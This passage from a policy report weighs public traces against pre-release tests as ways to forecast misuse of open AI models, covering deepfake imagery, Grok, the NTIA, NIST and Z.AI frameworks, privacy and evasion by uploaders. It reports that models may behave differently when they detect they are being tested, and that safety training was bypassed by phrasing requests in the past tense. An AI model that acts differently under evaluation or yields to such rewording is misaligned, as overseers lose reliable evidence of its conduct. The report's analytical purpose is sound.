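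The hub counts were least accurate about who the victims were, since they covered almost entirely famous people and most requests on 4chan were for people who weren't famous. A government that relied on the hub counts might fund a service for actresses' lawyers when teachers and local police needed the help.

Tests before release can cover the harm more directly, since the testers choose what to ask. But they seldom provide information about victims. A test can establish that a generator will undress a person in a photograph, but not whether users will target singers or schoolgirls.

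### How much, and when

None of the counts gives a usable estimate of how much misuse occurs. The same number of LoRAs could produce a few thousand pictures or many millions, and the number of files counted changes for reasons unrelated to abuse. When Flux came out, people remade their add-ons for it. After a free tool appeared, the monthly number of new uncensored language models rose to nearly four times its earlier average. After Civitai banned likenesses, uploaders stopped naming the people in their files.

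Test scores don't show how much misuse will occur either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in pre-release tests and in the real world, and warns that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how a model will behave. It mentions error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones, so some harms appeared only after deployment. Researchers have also bypassed safety training with a change in wording as small as putting a harmful request in the past tense.

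Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations. This is mostly a concern for tests of how a model tends to behave. A tester who trains a model to attack a network, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has more reason to trust the result, because the training rewards the model for trying.

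Tests have one clear advantage, which is that a developer can act on the results before releasing the weights. All evidence of the model's spread comes later, although it may still come before most of the harm. The best example of such an early warning is the July 2024 one about CSAM, which analysts reached by reading offenders' forums and watching the technology improve, without using download counts.

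### Rare catastrophe and frequent abuse

Tests and traces can measure different harms, which makes it hard to tell which predicts misuse better. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for help with biological weapons and hacking, while the 4chan study counted fake sexual images. gpt-oss can't draw a picture and Wan can't correct a laboratory protocol, so either could top a list of the most dangerous open models, depending on which harm the list covers.

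A regulator might try to combine the two lists by multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity. If a language model adds a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, it adds an average of ten deaths a year. If the chance is one in 1,000, the average is 100. Nobody can measure such a probability to within a factor of ten, and the regulator would still have to decide how many deaths equal 50,000 humiliated women. The final ranking would mostly reflect these two guesses, so it is more honest to keep the lists separate.

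Predictions about frequent abuse are also easier to check than predictions about a catastrophe that may never happen. A forecaster can predict the level of frequent abuse in January, check the prediction in July and improve the method. But we learn almost nothing about the risk of a catastrophe from a year without one, as the gpt-oss case showed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. That absence is some evidence of safety, but it is so weak that the warning is right in practice.

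Forecasters of catastrophic misuse can at least check the intermediate steps they predict. A model's high score on a biology test implies that a novice using it would make fewer mistakes in the laboratory, which an experiment with harmless materials could test. A high score on a hacking test implies that certain tasks will become easier for attackers, which incident reports might eventually confirm. Such checks would improve the tests without anyone waiting for a disaster.

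Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The most elaborate public test of an open release, however, was for a model that generates only text. Developers have understandably put most effort into the dangers that could kill the most people, but the harm that is already common has received very little testing.

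### Grok and the case against openness

In early 2026, people used Grok, xAI's hosted system, to make far more sexualised images than any forum in this report produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated three million in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. Even if only one in a hundred was explicit enough to count in the 4chan study, that would be 2,700 a day, more than four times the board's output.

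None of the traces in the table would have given any warning that Grok would be misused, because it had no public weights and therefore no LoRAs of actresses, quantized copies or downloads to count. A test before release could have helped, and it would only have required asking the system to undress a consenting adult in a photograph.

The episode makes it hard to argue that openness is the main cause of fake sexual images. A popular, easy-to-use product with weak safeguards can do more damage in two weeks than a specialised forum does in years. Tse and colleagues also note that people have misused closed systems through their ordinary user interfaces, and that customers can fine-tune some hosted models to weaken their safeguards.

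The provider of a hosted system has logs and can change the system overnight, which nobody can do for the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers. These advantages help only if the provider uses them, and they do little for the people whose pictures have already spread.

We also can't tell how many fake images each kind of system adds beyond those people would have made anyway. If Grok had refused, some of its users would have gone to a nudify website, and many of those websites probably run open models. Others would have done nothing, because Grok appealed to them partly by requiring no effort. Similarly, for any image on 4chan, we can't tell whether its maker would have used a system like Grok if open models had been unavailable.

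### NTIA's indicators and thresholds

In its 2024 plan, the US telecommunications agency NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act when a risk crossed one. It emphasized leading indicators, which are signs of abilities that open models don't have yet but probably will. The most useful of these are the abilities of today's closed models. If a closed model can suddenly break into networks, an open model may later be able to do the same.

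NTIA calls the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway". The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the runway for hacking was four to seven months for the open models of spring and summer 2026. That is enough time to warn hospitals and fix software, but few governments could write, pass and enforce a new rule so quickly. Governments also learn how long the runway was only after an open model has caught up.

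An appendix gives an example grid. One side is how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If a person with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If making it takes a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government should do nothing. NTIA stresses that the grid is only an illustration.

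The grid's great merit is that officials commit to a response before they know which company it will affect. It also reminds them that restricting a chemical may work better than restricting a model. But a model's position in the grid depends on what experts think a person could do with the model. The grid doesn't record whether anyone has tried, and nobody has shown that its thresholds correspond to any particular amount of harm.

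NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks from open models. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that the models' marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify even with perfect forecasts of what the models can do.

The plan lost its political support in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the 2023 Biden executive order on AI that had led to the report. In August 2026, Tech Brew reported that a new voluntary White House review would test the hacking abilities of the most advanced closed models before release, but not those of open-weight models. The review could still supply the leading indicator that NTIA wanted, since closed models show which abilities are coming to open ones, but it wouldn't show when an open model had reached them.

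Tech Brew suggests that one reason for the exclusion is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model after the government has reviewed it. That is a weak objection to reviewing hacking ability, though it would be a strong one to reviewing safeguards, because removing a model's refusals doesn't remove its skills. If anything, testers can learn more from an open model, since they can do to it what an attacker would.

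### NIST's list of gaps

Rao and colleagues published NIST's study of monitoring in March 2026, after three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. The study mainly lists what monitors lack. It covers individual AI systems and deliberately excludes the wider spread of models, such as how many people adopt them, so most of the traces in this report are outside its scope.

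The study's list of obstacles is still useful. One is the shortage of "ground truth", meaning reliable records of what happened that a measurement can be checked against. Another is that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a forecast checked against an incident database may only predict what journalists find interesting. One participant said that many organisations do not watch for people fine-tuning models to generate CSAM. The study also cites a proposal to compare tests before deployment with results afterwards and use each to improve the other, which would in effect test predictive validity.

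NIST does not tell anyone to carry out the monitoring. On the study's web page, NIST (2026) asks for comments and leaves open how often to monitor and whether the frequency should depend on the risk. These questions are reasonable to ask before writing a standard, but a hub that wants to start soon would get little guidance.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues accept more fully than the American documents do that developers can't see what happens after release. They suggest that developers instead study abuse of similar hosted models, examine public derivatives, and share warnings and incident reports with each other. They say that none of these measures fully makes up for this lack of visibility, though they may reveal types of misuse that developers hadn't considered.

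Abuse of hosted models is the most original of the three signals, and Z.AI is well placed to use it because it sells access to its own open models. The main weakness is that cautious criminals avoid systems with logs, so Z.AI would probably see what careless people attempt but might entirely miss misuse on people's own machines.

Before release, the framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model with ordinary precautions, but they stage or restrict the release of a yellow one and hold back a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its release, hubs and other companies have to respond. Developers are also meant to review whether small increases in risk over many releases have added up to a large one.

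It has no rule for moving a released model from green to red. It recommends a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the setting in which it runs and society's defences. Two sensible people could reach opposite conclusions about the same thousand uncensored derivatives, and a developer with a commercial interest in open releases would find it easy to conclude that a model is green.

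Z.AI could have tested its own proposal with GLM-5.3. During the two weeks when the model ran only on the company's servers, Z.AI could have recorded which kinds of abuse it saw and how common each was. Six months later, another organisation could have checked this forecast by counting the derivatives and forum posts for each kind. The forecast might have been poor, but it would have been the first of its type.

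The European Union relies less on monitoring. According to Özcan and colleagues, because open models are hard to monitor, its 2025 code of practice encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models. This is sensible for biological weapons, where a warning after release could come too late, but it would do little about a LoRA that someone else makes after release to generate images of a classmate.

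### Privacy

Better monitoring could easily turn into surveillance. If a hub recorded everyone who downloaded an uncensored model, the list would include security researchers, novelists and people who were just curious. A list of people who downloaded a LoRA of a particular woman might include the woman herself, checking what it could do. Leaving out names isn't always enough to keep people anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of someone's activity can help an outsider identify them.

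Most of the measurements in this report don't need such lists because they use public uploads, public posts and totals. When there is reason to suspect a particular account, a court can order a hub to hand over that account's records. The only way to observe private use at home directly would be to put monitoring software on people's own computers. Hospitals and law firms run open models partly so that sensitive documents never leave the building, and monitoring would take that benefit away from them and everyone else. None of the plans above proposes this, and accepting the resulting blind spot seems better than monitoring people's computers.

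### Harmless developers

False alarms harm uploaders even when the hub eventually corrects them. In the invented example, 495 people uploaded something harmless and came under suspicion. Some would stop publishing, especially those whose legitimate work resembles abuse, such as security researchers and people who make nude art with adult models.

The hub can limit the damage by having a moderator review each flagged file, removing only those that fail the review, and letting uploaders appeal. At ten minutes per file, one moderator would need about 96 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to review all 575 flagged files. A large company could spare the time, but a small volunteer archive would probably either ignore the flags or delete every flagged file.

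MacCarthy (2026) argues for much stronger measures in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He wants the government to review open models like closed ones and ban those that fail. He answers the objection that criminals would download banned models anyway by arguing that most people get models from hubs and run the large ones on rented servers, and that American law can be applied to both. He compares this to gun control, which he says works without disarming every criminal.

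His reply is persuasive about casual users, who give up when something becomes hard to find, but less so about people like those who rebuilt part of Civitai's deleted collection on another hub within two months. The larger problem with a ban is that no one has yet shown that any test or public trace can separate dangerous models from the rest well enough to justify taking a useful product from everyone.

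### Abusers who adapt

Workshop participants raised with NIST the problem of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The public traces of open models are very vulnerable to this. Mai and colleagues point out that uploaders supply many of the signals themselves, can easily falsify them, and can move to private forums, file-sharing sites or messaging channels. Some applications are already partly hidden. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 110 projects on GitHub that connect to Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model as a chatbot without visiting a hub or knowing what they are talking to.

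In the earlier example of a hub with 10,000 files, suppose the uploaders of half of the 80 correctly flagged files rename them. The flag now catches 40 misused files and still wrongly marks 495 harmless ones. Precision falls from 14% to about 7%, and recall from 80% to 40%. The number of flagged files drops only from 575 to 535, so the hub's staff might not notice. If they did check the flagged files, they would find half as many abusive ones as before and could easily conclude that abuse had halved.

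Keeping the flag secret makes it harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether it works. To allow such checks, the hub could publish a hash of its forecast, which fixes the contents without revealing them, and give the forecast to an independent auditor. Combining several signals would also make evasion harder, since disguising a file's name, sample pictures and weights takes more effort than changing its title.

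The hub should also check some of the files that it didn't flag. If moderators followed up 500 of these files, chosen at random, they would find about one misused file on average before the renaming and about three afterwards. That difference could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 files, they would find about 11 before and 32 after, a much clearer difference. But at ten minutes a file, the work would take more than 800 hours.
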